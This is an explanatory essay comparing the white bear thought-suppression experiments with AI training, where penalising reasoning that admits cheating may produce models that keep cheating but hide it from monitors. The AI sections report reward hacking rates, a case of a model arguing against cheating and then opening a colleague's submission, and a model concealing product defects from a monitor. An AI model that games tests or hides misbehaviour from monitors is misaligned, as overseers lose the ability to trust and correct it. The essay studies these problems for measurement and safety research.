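# Suppression backfire: rebounding thoughts in people and hidden reasoning in AI models

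## What is being compared, and how can hiding be told from stopping?

Suppression backfire happens when an effort to get rid of something produces more of it, or leaves it in place but harder to see. Researchers have looked for it in people and in AI models. In 1987, the psychologists Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked students not to think of a white bear (*Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*). The students thought of it anyway, and when later allowed to think of it, they did so more than students who had not first tried to suppress it. More recently, AI researchers have penalised language models during training for writing in their reasoning that they were about to cheat. Such a penalty can produce a model that keeps cheating but stops writing about it, as Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a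 nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

In both findings, someone tries to suppress a sign of trouble and the trouble persists. But the person ends up having the thought more often, while the model may cheat as much as before and leave less evidence of it. The researchers also measured different things. Psychologists count thoughts, and have to rely on people to report them. A model's cheating is an act on a computer, which usually leaves traces whether or not the model writes about it. Most of what follows depends on whether anyone checked those traces.

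### How training comes to reward cheating

A language model is a program that produces text a word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Its weights, a very large set of numbers, determine which continuations are likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights through training rather than by hand. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. In post-training, they prepare the resulting general-purpose model for use. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for desirable outputs and a penalty for undesirable ones.

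"Reward" here means only a number. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a programming problem and three pass the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.3. A common form of reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make each passing attempt more probable, with strength proportional to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and each failing attempt less probable, with strength proportional to 0.3. The adjustment applies to the whole attempt, including any reasoning before the answer.

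That calculation doesn't depend on how an attempt passed. If two of the three passing attempts found the answer key, they still get their 0.7. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* makes the same point about the training method behind most recent progress: the checking program looks at the final result, so a dishonest method gains as much as an honest one.

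This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored. The US standards agency NIST describes it as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Reward hacking is older than language models. In a well-known case from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, the company trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The points were a proxy for winning the race, but the program could score highly without winning. Rogero observes that most measures used in training are also proxies, with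 passing tests standing in for working code and user ratings for helpful conversation.

Unlike the boat, many language models reason in words before they answer, producing text called the chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light, which lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. In the example, a model that answers immediately says "a sugar cube" and defends that answer. A model that reasons first considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then chooses the coffee bean as the better fit, especially given the morning light.

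*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning might be informative about misbehaviour. Training that scores only the final result puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things that the model has learned to leave out of its answers. On long problems, the model also needs the text as working memory, because the usual architecture cannot carry out enough steps in sequence without it. On easier problems, it doesn't need to think out loud but tends to anyway. In both cases, models that cheat often write that they are going to, in phrases such as "Let's hack". This is the reason for using a monitor, a program (often another language model) that reads a model's reasoning or output and flags misbehaviour.

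Even without interference, it is uncertain how much a monitor can detect. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. A monitor that relied on stated rationales would have missed the other 28%. Thaman also found that models often presented an exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so some of the rationales would have been easy to misread.

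### How often current models cheat

The AI security startup Gray Swan runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of safety tests, one of which measures reward hacking across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8%. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan sets the target very close to zero because agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) have chances to cheat many times a day. At 0.8%, an agent with a hundred such chances a day would still cheat five or six times a week.

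A second benchmark, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine agents and found overall cheating rates from 11.2% to 77.9%. Three models appear in both sets of results, and all three cheated more often on CheatBench: Claude Opus 5.5 at 11%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 75% and Grok 4.7 at 78%. The results don't contradict each other, because a model's cheating rate depends on which temptations the testers include, and it means little unless the tasks are named. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never cheated on CheatBench's creative writing tasks but cheated on 62% of its mathematical research tasks.

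These rates don't show how each developer trained its model's reasoning. A low score could come from a developer who closed the loopholes in the training tasks, or from one who penalised the model for cheating and happened to get a real change in behaviour. A high score doesn't reveal its cause either. The two benchmarks do establish that developers have plenty of cheating to suppress, and therefore a continuing reason to penalise it.

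### What a penalty can do

An obvious next step for a developer whose monitor keeps flagging cheating is to feed the flags back into training. In the example of the ten attempts, this could mean subtracting 1 point whenever the monitor flags the reasoning. A cheat mentioned in the flagged reasoning now earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a failure, while an honest pass and a cheat that the reasoning does not mention both still earn 1. The new scoring makes openly mentioned cheating less probable, as the developer wanted, but it does not distinguish between a model that stops cheating and one that hides it. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, considers this a practical risk. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, he describes evading the monitor as the most efficient way for such models to get their reward.

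The outcome is abstention if the model stops the penalised behaviour, and obfuscation if the behaviour continues but the visible reasoning no longer reveals it. Obfuscation here describes a pattern in what the model does and writes, which the scoring above could produce even in a system with no plan to deceive anyone. Rebound, a term from the psychology of thought suppression, would be an increase in the behaviour after the penalty ends, to a level higher than if the penalty had never been applied.

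Abstention and obfuscation are easy to mistake for one another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model works through 100 tasks, cheats on 60 of them, and says so in its chain of thought each time. The monitor catches every stated cheat and raises no false alarms, so it flags 60 tasks. The developer then trains the model with a penalty on flagged reasoning and runs the same 100 tasks again, and the monitor flags 5.

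| Invented case | Cheats | Cheats stated in the reasoning | Monitor's flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| After it, if the model abstains | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After it, if the model obfuscates | 55 | 5 | 5 |

The developer would like to report that cheating fell from 60 to 5, and perhaps it did. But 55 cheats, of which the model states 5, produce exactly the same reading. In symbols, let C be the number of cheats, r the share of them that the monitor catches (its recall) and F the number of flags. With no false alarms,

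F = C × r.

Before the penalty this is 60 × 1. Afterwards it is 5, which could be 5 × 1, 55 × 1/11, or 20 × 1/4. In the last case, the model has partly stopped and partly begun hiding. The monitor measures only F, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. The developer can't use the value of r measured before training, because the penalty may have changed it. A better monitor of the same kind wouldn't help, because the one in the example already caught everything the model stated.

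*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a similar case in an experiment on GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, in a customer-support role. The researchers followed an existing method. They trained the model on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects, and then on documents describing a monitor and the threat of shutdown if the monitor detected the concealment. When a product was defective, the model denied it in 55.6% of cases, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. Anyone who counted only the denials the monitor caught would have put the deception rate at about 22% instead of 55.6%. The experiment didn't penalize the chain of thought, so it isn't evidence of what such penalties do. But it did measure C and r separately, because the researchers knew which products were defective and could check the model's replies against the facts.

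### Counting the cheats some other way

To tell whether a model has stopped cheating or is hiding it, testers need a way to count cheats that doesn't depend on the monitor. One way is to plant an opportunity to cheat. In one CheatBench task, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from visual clues alone, but the testers leave an accessible file containing the coordinates and mention it in the photograph's metadata. Trying to read or use the file counts as cheating, though merely noticing the mention does not. The attempt leaves a record regardless of what the agent writes about it.

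Phan and colleagues describe a case that shows the value of such a record. Claude Opus 5 was asked to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities, and a stray log file revealed the location of a colleague's submission. After seven of its designs were rejected, the model went looking for that submission. In the recorded summary of its reasoning, it noted that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its own capabilities and that it should not look. Its next command opened the submission. A monitor that read only the reasoning up to that command would have seen the model arguing against cheating.

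Programming tasks allow other checks. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a setting in which agents could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. They measured cheating with unseen tests, language-model judges and a detector for edited test files, and compared all three with human review. The judges did very well in unambiguous cases, and the unseen tests added little.

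That result is encouraging but needs careful interpretation, because a language model acting as judge is itself a kind of monitor. If it reads the chain of thought, reasoning that has become uninformative to the first monitor may also be uninformative to the judge. A judge that works from the code and commands is more reliable. A measure's independence therefore depends on which evidence it uses. Planted opportunities also have a limit, which Phan and colleagues acknowledge. A low score shows that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planned, but it may have taken others.

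For the same reason, a clean chain of thought is weak evidence that a model has stopped misbehaving. Korbak and colleagues, who favour monitoring, warn that when a task does not require written reasoning, a model can do the incriminating reasoning internally and write something that looks benign. Experimenters who want to detect obfuscation therefore report both how often the model cheats and how often the monitor detects it. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen*, a study of small models trained under such penalties, interprets frequent cheating with rare detection as obfuscation.

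Measuring rebound requires another count after the penalty is removed. A person can stop suppressing a thought when told to, but a training penalty has already changed the model's weights, so removing it means training the model further without it before counting again. In the invented example, rebound would be more than 60 cheats out of 100. A return to 60 would show only that the penalty's effect had worn off. Even then, 60 is the right baseline only if cheating would have stayed at that level without the penalty, which is doubtful because successful cheats during training reinforce cheating. A careful experiment would compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained for just as long without the penalty, much as the white bear experiment compared people who had suppressed the thought with people who had not.

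Cheats still have to be counted independently of the monitor after the penalty ends. Suppose the model cheated 55 times under the penalty but stated only 5 of those cheats in its reasoning, then cheated 55 times after the penalty ended and stated all of them. The monitor's flags would rise from 5 to 55, which would look like a sharp relapse even though the model was cheating as often as before.

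## What did the white bear experiments find?

In 1863, Dostoyevsky raised the problem of trying not to think about a white bear, according to Harvard University's *Thought Suppression*. Wegner and colleagues turned it into a laboratory task for 34 undergraduates at Trinity University in Texas. Each student sat alone with a tape recorder and practised saying whatever came to mind for five minutes, then completed two more five-minute periods. In the suppression period, the student kept talking while trying not to think of a white bear, and rang a bell whenever they mentioned or thought of one. The expression period was the same, except that the student tried to think of a white bear. Seventeen students started with suppression and the other seventeen with expression.

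Coders then listened to the tapes and counted each bell ring or spoken mention of the bear as one sign of the thought, and a ring and mention together also counted as one. Students who suppressed first averaged 6.3 signs in the suppression period, and students who suppressed after expressing averaged 7.3, so both groups thought of the bear more than once a minute. Many announced a plan to think of something else, such as the light switch, and talked about it for a while. The thought of the bear almost always returned when they had finished a sentence and fallen silent. They improved with time, and by the last minute most students showed one sign or none, according to Wegner and Schneider in *Mental Control*.

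These figures show that suppression was hard, but not whether trying to suppress thoughts of the bear made them more frequent during the attempt. To find out, the experiment would have needed a group of students who heard about the bear and were then free to think of anything.

The better-known result is that students who had just spent five minutes suppressing the bear averaged 22.1 signs of it in the expression period, about 35% more than the 16.4 for students who began by expressing. If suppression had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 3 times in 100. The students who had suppressed first also rang the bell increasingly often as the expression period went on, while ringing declined over the course of all the other periods.

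### What the rebound was a count of

In the expression period, the experimenter asked everyone to think of a white bear, so the rebound was a difference in how readily people thought of it on purpose. That is different from a thought coming back uninvited, which is what people who worry about suppression usually fear.

Merckelbach, Muris and colleagues (1991), in *Rebound Effects of Thought Suppression*, used a looser instruction, telling people that they could think of a white bear but didn't have to, and found no rebound. In another experiment with the same wording, people who had suppressed the thought well reported fewer thoughts of the bear afterwards than people who had suppressed it badly. Wegner and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that the most successful suppressors might end up the most obsessed. The original count is compatible with these results because the task was different,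 but the inference from white bears to real obsessions looks much less secure.

Wegner and Schneider themselves had doubts about that step, because people in ordinary life don't report their thoughts aloud, and the thoughts they try to suppress usually matter more to them than a bear does. A follow-up by Chandler and Wegner dropped the bell and the reporting. Students talked freely about any of five topics, some related to white bears (such as icebergs) and some not (such as gym shorts). Those who had first suppressed thoughts of the bear talked more about the bear-related topics than those who had not. But the experimenters had again asked them to think of a white bear, so the study removed the artificial reporting but kept the instruction.

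The order of the tasks is also a problem. The 22.1 comes from the second period and the 16.4 from the first, so the students with the higher count had five more minutes of practice at reporting their thoughts. That practice could have raised their count. In another follow-up, people who had no practice period reported fewer thoughts of the bear while suppressing, perhaps because they were not yet comfortable admitting to them. But students generally lost interest in the bear as a period went on, and boredom should have lowered the later count. The design can't separate the effects of practice and boredom from the effect of suppression.

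### Why would a suppressed thought come back?

Wegner and colleagues considered several existing theories before proposing their own. Freud's account of repression fit poorly because it concerns threatening thoughts, and the students had little reason to find a white bear threatening.

The results didn't fit reactance theory, though it had looked more promising. The theory holds that people want a thing more when someone restricts their freedom to have it, so a ban on the bear would make the bear attractive. But the experimenter had also restricted the students who expressed first, by ordering them to think of the bear. By the same logic, they should have wanted to avoid it and suppressed it unusually well when their turn came. Instead, they showed 7.3 signs, if anything slightly more than the 6.3 of the students who suppressed first.

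The results did not fit an explanation of the rebound based on self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from what they do. On this explanation, a student who kept thinking of the bear despite the ban might conclude that bears were interesting, and so think of them more once the ban ended. The students who failed most at suppression should then have reported the most bear thoughts afterwards. But among those who suppressed first, the correlation between the two periods was −0.10, which is close to zero. Among those who expressed first it was 0.55, so students who reported many bear thoughts in one period tended to report many in the other.

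This evidence is weaker than it looks. With 17 people, an observed correlation of −0.10 is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.4, which would be consistent with self-perception theory. Wegner and colleagues also report that the two correlations differ at p < 0.01, but the usual test for two separate groups of this size gives about 0.06. *A motivational model of post-suppressional rebound* later proposed a similar idea, that people take the difficulty of suppressing a thought as a sign that they want to have it. In experiments supporting that model, the rebound disappeared when people attributed the difficulty to something external.

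In 1987, Wegner and colleagues favored an explanation called negative cueing. (Wegner's better-known theory, that the mind's search for the unwanted thought brings it back, dates from 1994.) "Not a white bear" gives a person nothing in particular to attend to, so a student who wants to avoid the bear looks around for a substitute and settles on, say, the light switch. There is little to think about in a light switch, so the student's attention drifts. The student then tries to recall the task and remembers the white bear. The student picks something else, perhaps the tape recorder, and the same thing happens again.

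Each substitute thought comes to mind just after the bear, and a weak association forms between the two. After five minutes, the student faintly links the bear to much of the room, such as the light switch, and to much of what they have recently been thinking about. All of these then serve as reminders when the experimenter asks for thoughts of a white bear. A student who starts by deliberately thinking about the bear forms few such links, because that student thinks about things already related to bears, such as zoos, the North Pole and black noses.

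### The red Volkswagen

If negative cueing is right, someone who always turns to the same substitute should link the bear mainly to that one thing, and should rebound less. Suppression might be no easier, because a single substitute soon gets dull. Wegner and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 49 students, not counting five whose recordings were inaudible. Two groups repeated the original procedure, one in each order. Another group suppressed first and was told to think of a red Volkswagen if a white bear came to mind, a technique called focused distraction. These students seem to have followed the instruction, mentioning the car an average of three times each and staying on it for about seven seconds at a time.

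The coders counted occurrences of the bear as before, and this time they also measured how many seconds each student spent talking about it.

| Group | Occurrences while suppressing | Occurrences while expressing | Seconds while suppressing | Seconds while expressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed first (15 students) | 4.13 | 15.47 | 9.07 | 64.87 |
| Suppressed first (17) | 9.17 | 34.05 | 7.71 | 115.53 |
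| Suppressed first, with the Volkswagen (17) | 5.94 | 21.00 | 9.24 | 65.18 |

The rebound appeared again. Students who had suppressed without help thought of the bear an average of 34.05 times in the expression period, more than twice as often as students who expressed first. For students who had used the Volkswagen as a distraction, the average was 21.00. During suppression, the Volkswagen group thought of the bear 5.94 times, compared with 9.17 for students without the distraction, but Wegner and colleagues did not find this difference statistically reliable, and the Volkswagen group spent slightly more seconds thinking of the bear.

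Whether thinking of a Volkswagen removed the rebound or only reduced it depends on the measure. The Volkswagen group and the students who expressed the thought first spent nearly the same number of seconds thinking about the bear. But the Volkswagen group thought of it about 36% more often, a difference proportionally as large as the whole rebound in the first experiment. This difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a real one.

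During the suppression period, the students who suppressed without help also reported more than twice as many bears as the students who expressed first, which had not happened in the first experiment. In all three groups, the expression count was between 3.5 and 3.8 times the suppression count. This pattern could have arisen if chance had put more students who rang the bell readily into one group. Wegner and colleagues responded that the group that suppressed without help spent no more time thinking about the bear than the others during suppression, and much more during expression. This is a reasonable answer, though the differences in time during expression were only marginally significant (p < 0.06).

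The same two numbers, 9.17 and 4.13, also support reactance theory. The theory had failed in the first experiment because students ordered to think of the bear were no better at suppressing it afterward. In the second experiment they were better, at least by the count of occurrences. Wegner and colleagues were unsure why.

Some results within the Volkswagen group also didn't fit negative cueing. If the hypothesis were right, students who thought about the car more should have thought about the bear less later. Instead, the two had a weak positive correlation (0.33, after controlling for how often each student had thought of the bear while suppressing), which was not significant. Wegner and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an anomaly for their hypothesis or a result of having too few participants, and they described the experiment as only a first test of the idea.

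### Changing the room and the mood

Later work by the same researchers tested negative cueing more directly. If the surroundings become reminders, changing them should weaken the rebound. In an experiment described by Wegner and Schneider, students suppressed thoughts of the bear while watching slides of either classroom scenes or household appliances, then expressed those thoughts while watching the same theme or the other one. Students who saw a new theme thought of the bear reliably less than students who saw the old theme again. *The Role of Thought Suppression in the Bonding of Thought and Mood* (Wenzlaff, Klein and Wegner, 1991) reports that the rebound returned when the original slides were shown again in a later expression period.

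This is better evidence than the Volkswagen result. A difference in people's willingness to ring a bell might explain the counts in the second experiment, but it is hard to see why that willingness would depend on pictures of household appliances.

Wenzlaff and colleagues found much the same with mood. They had 112 students write down their thoughts for nine minutes while upbeat or sombre music played. Half tried to think of a white bear and half tried not to. After 15 minutes of anagrams, everyone tried to think of the bear, again with music. The rebound was strongest in students who heard music of the same mood both times. Judges also rated how positive the thoughts just before and after each mention of the bear were. These thoughts matched the mood of the music much more in students who were suppressing the bear than in those who were thinking of it on purpose. This is some evidence about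 how the links form, and it fits the claim that people who suppress a thought turn to whatever else is on their minds.

The design also removed the problem with the order of the tasks, because both groups had their final expression period at the same point in the session. But it introduced another problem, because the comparison students had already spent nine minutes thinking about white bears by then and may have grown tired of them.

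### How much can groups of 15 to 17 show?

A common way to state the size of an effect is d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For two groups of n people, it can be worked out from the F statistic that Wegner and colleagues published for the expression period of their first experiment:

d = √(F × 2/n) = √(5.05 × 2/17) ≈ 0.77.

That is a fairly large effect by the usual conventions, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 1.47, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The effect size applies to the square roots of the counts, which the researchers used to even out the spread between groups.

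Experiments with small groups also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 17 people in each group, a difference is significant only if the observed d is at least about 0.7. If the true d were 0.3, an experiment of this size would find a significant rebound only about one time in eight, and its estimate would then be more than twice the true effect. Because journals mostly publish significant results, the first published estimate of an effect is often too high for this reason alone.

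The rebound recurred with new participants in the second experiment, which makes a pure fluke less likely. But that experiment came from the same laboratory, and its main count has the bell-ringing problem. These students do seem to have found the bear hard to suppress, since every group in both experiments kept reporting it. The rebound was worth following up, but two experiments were not enough to measure its size. That requires analysing many studies together, and *Ironic effects of thought suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2019) later did so.

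## Why might mental load make suppression fail?

Negative cueing explains why a thought might return after suppression, once the light switch and the tape recorder have become reminders of the bear, but it doesn't explain the first failure. Wallaert, Ward and Mann point out in *Taming the white bear* (2023) that people often think of the bear soon after the task begins, before they have had time to form reminders or react to earlier failures. Wegner explained this with ironic process theory, which he set out in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994).

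### Two searches

To keep a white bear out of mind, a person has to think about other things and notice if the thought of the bear returns. In Wegner's theory, a separate mental process does each job. The operating process looks for anything that isn't a white bear, such as the furniture or plans for dinner. It is conscious and takes effort, so distractions easily interrupt it. The monitoring process looks for the bear, and it is unconscious and takes little effort. When it detects a thought of the bear close to awareness, it restarts the operating process.

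Searching for a thought makes it easier to bring to mind, much as reading a word makes it easier to recognise a moment later. The monitoring process, which checks for failures of suppression, therefore makes those failures slightly more likely. This hardly matters while a person has attention to spare, because the operating process keeps supplying other things to think about. The effect is much stronger under cognitive load, a second demand on attention such as holding a nine-digit number in memory, because load disrupts the operating process but leaves the monitoring process running.

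A rough formula makes the predictions easier to compare. Let b be how readily the thought would come to mind if the person made no attempt to control it, m the amount that the monitoring process adds, and e the amount that the operating process takes away. During suppression, the thought's readiness is

b + m − e.

Without load, e is larger than m, so suppression mostly works, with occasional lapses. Under heavy load, e shrinks towards zero and leaves b + m. The person should then have the thought more often than someone who never tried to avoid it. This is called immediate enhancement. If load merely stopped people from suppressing, the thought would only return to b, so only a result above b would need something like Wegner's monitoring process to explain it.

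The theory is less definite about what happens after suppression. According to Wegner's *Why the Mind Wanders*, the monitoring process runs for as long as the person intends to control the thought. If both processes stopped when the intention did, readiness would return to b and there would be no rebound. To predict a rebound, the theory has to assume that m outlasts e, either because the search continues for a while or because its effects fade slowly. Load at that stage should make little difference, since it works by disrupting the effort to suppress, and that effort has already ended.

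When someone instead tries to concentrate on a bear, the monitoring process searches for thoughts of anything else, so load should bring irrelevant thoughts to mind. Wegner expected this effect to be weaker than in suppression, because the search is spread over many possible distractions rather than focused on a single target.

### Words, colours and moods under load

In *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts*, Wegner and Erber (1992) asked people either to think about a target word, such as "house", or to avoid thinking about it. The participants then gave associations to prompts, some related to the target ("home") and some not ("adult"). Time pressure served as the mental load. Among people avoiding the target, those in a hurry gave it in response to related prompts more often than those who had time. They even gave it more often than hurried people who were trying to think about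 it.

People said a forbidden word more often than one they were trying to think about, which is striking but doesn't establish a result above b. By Wegner's account, time pressure also weakens concentration and lets other words in, so the concentrating group may have been below b. The difference between hurried and unhurried suppressors also has a simpler explanation. "House" is an obvious reply to "home", and a person with a few more seconds can reject it and find another word. A better comparison would be with people who answered just as fast but had no instructions about the target.

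In another experiment, Wegner and Erber used a measure that doesn't depend on what people choose to say. People name the colour of a printed word more slowly when its meaning catches their attention, as their own name would. Under high load, people who were suppressing "house" were slower to name its colour than the colours of unrelated words, or of related words such as "home". This difference didn't appear in people suppressing the word under low load, or in people concentrating on it. Hearing the word in the instructions can't explain the delay, because those who concentrated on it had heard it too. But load didn't make distracting words more accessible during concentration, as the theory had also predicted it would. Wegner acknowledged that this needed further study.

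It did appear a year later, in a colour-naming experiment. Wegner, Erber and Zanakos (1993) reported the experiment in *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought*, and Wegner later described it in detail. Participants wrote about a personal success or failure for five minutes, then spent five more either thinking about it or trying not to. While still following that instruction, they pressed keys to identify the colours of words on a screen. "Success" or "failure" appeared 8 times among 64 unrelated words. Before each word, participants saw a number to remember, with two digits for low load or five for high load.

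People trying to think about the event under high load responded more slowly to unrelated words than to the target. Wegner argued that this ruled out forgetting as an explanation, because someone who had lost track of the instructions should have responded to both kinds of word at about the same speed. For people suppressing the event, high load made the target more accessible. The differences were small, with all average response times between 450 and 520 milliseconds. A slow response could also mean that the person had detected the forbidden word and was turning away from it, rather than having an unwanted thought.

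The same paper's mood experiment included the comparison that the word-association experiment lacked. Participants recalled a happy or sad event. The experimenters asked some to put themselves in a positive mood and others in a negative mood, and gave the rest no instructions about mood. Participants who tried to control their mood without a load succeeded, but those who tried while rehearsing a nine-digit number reported that their mood moved opposite to the direction they intended. If load had only prevented mood control, they should have felt much like the group given no mood instructions. b + m predicts this reversal, though the evidence for it is people's own reports of how they felt.

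Wegner also describes an experiment he ran with Erber and Bowman. Participants completed sentences such as "Women who go out with lots of men are...", and the experimenters told some of them to try not to be sexist. When participants had up to ten seconds to answer, the instruction reduced sexist completions. When they had to answer at once, those given the instruction gave more sexist completions than those who were not. This was true of men and women, and of people with more and less sexist attitudes. The result is harder to explain as a simple loss of control because the comparison group had no instruction.

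These two findings support the theory best, but neither counts unwanted thoughts, which is a significant gap. In his 2009 review, *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, Wegner acknowledged that when people report what they are thinking, suppressed thoughts return only sporadically during suppression. The effect shows up more readily in automatic measures such as colour naming. He added that ironic effects are often small, and that producing them in the laboratory often takes artificial loads or time pressure.

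### Do people decide that they want the thought?

The psychologists Jens Förster and Nira Liberman proposed the motivational inference model, in which people who struggle to suppress a thought take the difficulty as a sign that they want to think it. The thought's return then depends on how the person explains the difficulty, and that explanation has no role in Wegner's theory.

The two accounts therefore make opposite predictions about an obvious mental load. Wegner predicts that a memory task makes suppression more likely to fail, because it weakens the operating process. Förster and Liberman predict that the task can help, because someone who blames it for their failures has no reason to infer that they want to think about bears.

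In *Contrasting the Ironic Monitoring and Motivational Explanations of Postsuppressional Rebound*, Enticott and Gold (2002) tested this with 99 students, who suppressed thoughts of a white bear and then expressed them. Some students did a memory task while suppressing, and the experimenters encouraged them to blame their difficulty either on that task or on the requirement to suppress. Students who blamed the requirement rebounded more, although both groups had the same load. Other students waited between suppressing and expressing. The wait reduced the rebound only if the experimenters presented it as intentional. If the rebound were only the fading effect of a mental search, the reason given for the wait shouldn't have mattered.

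Enticott and Gold concluded that the motivational account was right, but their result doesn't fit it perfectly. In earlier work by Förster and Liberman, people who believed that suppression was hard for everyone had an external explanation for their failures and rebounded less. In Enticott and Gold's experiment, blaming the requirement to suppress went with more rebound, even though that sounds a lot like saying "suppression is hard." The motivational account needs to define more clearly which explanations count as excuses. The experiment divided 99 students among several conditions, so it can't settle this question alone.

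The model also predicts that acting on the inferred desire should satisfy it. *A motivational model of post-suppressional rebound* reports that expressing a suppressed thought made it less accessible afterwards. Wegner's theory doesn't predict this, though boredom with the topic might have the same effect. The desire may also affect behaviour. In an experiment by Denzler, Förster and colleagues, reported in *Aggressive, funny, and thirsty*, suppressing thoughts of thirst led people to drink more. The two accounts are harder to separate here, because a readily accessible thought of thirst could prompt someone to drink even if they hadn't inferred a desire.

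Slepian, Oikawa and Smyth (2014), in *Suppressing thoughts of evaluation while being evaluated*, extended the model from what happens after suppression to failures during it. They asked 30 students to avoid all thoughts of evaluation for five minutes and mark a tally for each one. Students told beforehand that difficulty meant they wanted to think about evaluation recorded an average of 9.00 such thoughts, compared with 5.06 among those told that difficulty came from the evaluative situation. Every student received one of these explanations, so the result doesn't show whether blaming the situation reduced the thoughts or blaming oneself increased them.

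Another of their experiments fits poorly with Wegner's ironic process theory. Sixteen students who tried to avoid thoughts of evaluation, with no added load, recorded an average of 9.47 such thoughts, compared with 4.82 for sixteen who could think about anything. According to the theory, the operating process should mostly succeed without added load, but the suppression group showed immediate enhancement. The counts in that group varied widely, however, so a few students may account for much of the difference.

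A third experiment added mental load and used a colour-naming task. Slepian and colleagues expected the task to feel like a test, which would give participants an external reason for thinking about evaluation. When participants suppressed those thoughts, the word became no more accessible, even though load should have exposed the monitoring process.

Even so, motivational inference can't be the whole explanation. People have to fail before they can draw conclusions from failing, so something else must cause the first intrusion. Wegner's monitoring process could cause it, and the person's interpretation of it could then determine how many more follow.

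### Does the prohibition create the desire?

Reactance could explain the first intrusion too, since a ban can make the bear attractive immediately. Wegner argued early on against reactance, treating an order to think of the bear as at least as restrictive as a ban. Wallaert and colleagues questioned this argument. In a pilot study, they gave 181 students candy. Students told not to eat it rated their freedom as more restricted than students given no instructions did (6.81 versus 5.80 on a nine-point scale). Students told to eat it felt no more restricted in their choice of other foods than a comparison group did.

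One explanation is that people under load attend to whichever pressure is strongest. Banning thoughts of the bear creates a strong pressure to think about it, and a distracted person has little attention left for the weaker pressure to comply. If so, weakening the ban should help most when load is high.

In the main experiment, 108 students held a one-digit or nine-digit number in memory while writing down their thoughts for five minutes. They ticked a column whenever they thought of a white bear. Half received the standard instruction to try not to think of one. The other half received the same instruction followed by "but of course if you need to, feel free".

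| Average number of white bear thoughts | One-digit number | Nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 3.19 | 6.00 |
| "Feel free" instruction | 2.77 | 3.19 |

Students given the standard instruction thought of the bear nearly twice as often when they had to remember the longer number, as Wegner would have predicted, but the longer number made almost no difference for students given permission to fail. Both groups remembered the nine digits about equally well, so the students given permission hadn't simply put more of their attention into the number.

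Wallaert and colleagues considered whether these students had stopped trying. In a follow-up with 40 people, reported effort was nearly the same under both instructions. In a larger one with 339, people with permission reported trying less hard (4.53 versus 5.23 on a nine-point scale). Wallaert and colleagues argued that these people were still making a substantial effort, and that an easier task would naturally need less.

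Wegner's theory can still explain the result without reactance. A half-hearted attempt to suppress should weaken both the monitoring process and the operating process. Under heavy load e is close to zero anyway, so a smaller m means fewer thoughts of the bear. Permission might also have affected the ticks, since someone who feels free to think of a bear may be less careful about recording it. And because every student was told to suppress, we can't tell from the experiment whether even the 6.00 was above b.

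A better test would use suppression that people choose for themselves. Wallaert and colleagues expect little reactance when avoiding a thought serves a person's own goals, so load should do little harm. Under Wegner's theory, load should cause failures no matter who set the goal.

### Is load just an interruption?

Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, object that load experiments usually add a second task, so people have to keep switching, and the switching might cause the intrusions. In the word-association experiment, a participant suppresses the target, listens to a prompt, gives an association and returns to suppressing. Research on task switching suggests that people inhibit one task when they move to the next and have to overcome that inhibition when they go back, which makes them slower and more prone to errors. Switching can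 also interrupt strategies that depend on repetition, such as running a tune through one's head, and can improve memory for irrelevant material.

Mamat and colleagues explain the mood experiment in a similar way. Recalling the number may bring other recent material back to mind, and the experimenters may have measured intrusions at their natural peak, before suppression had time to work.

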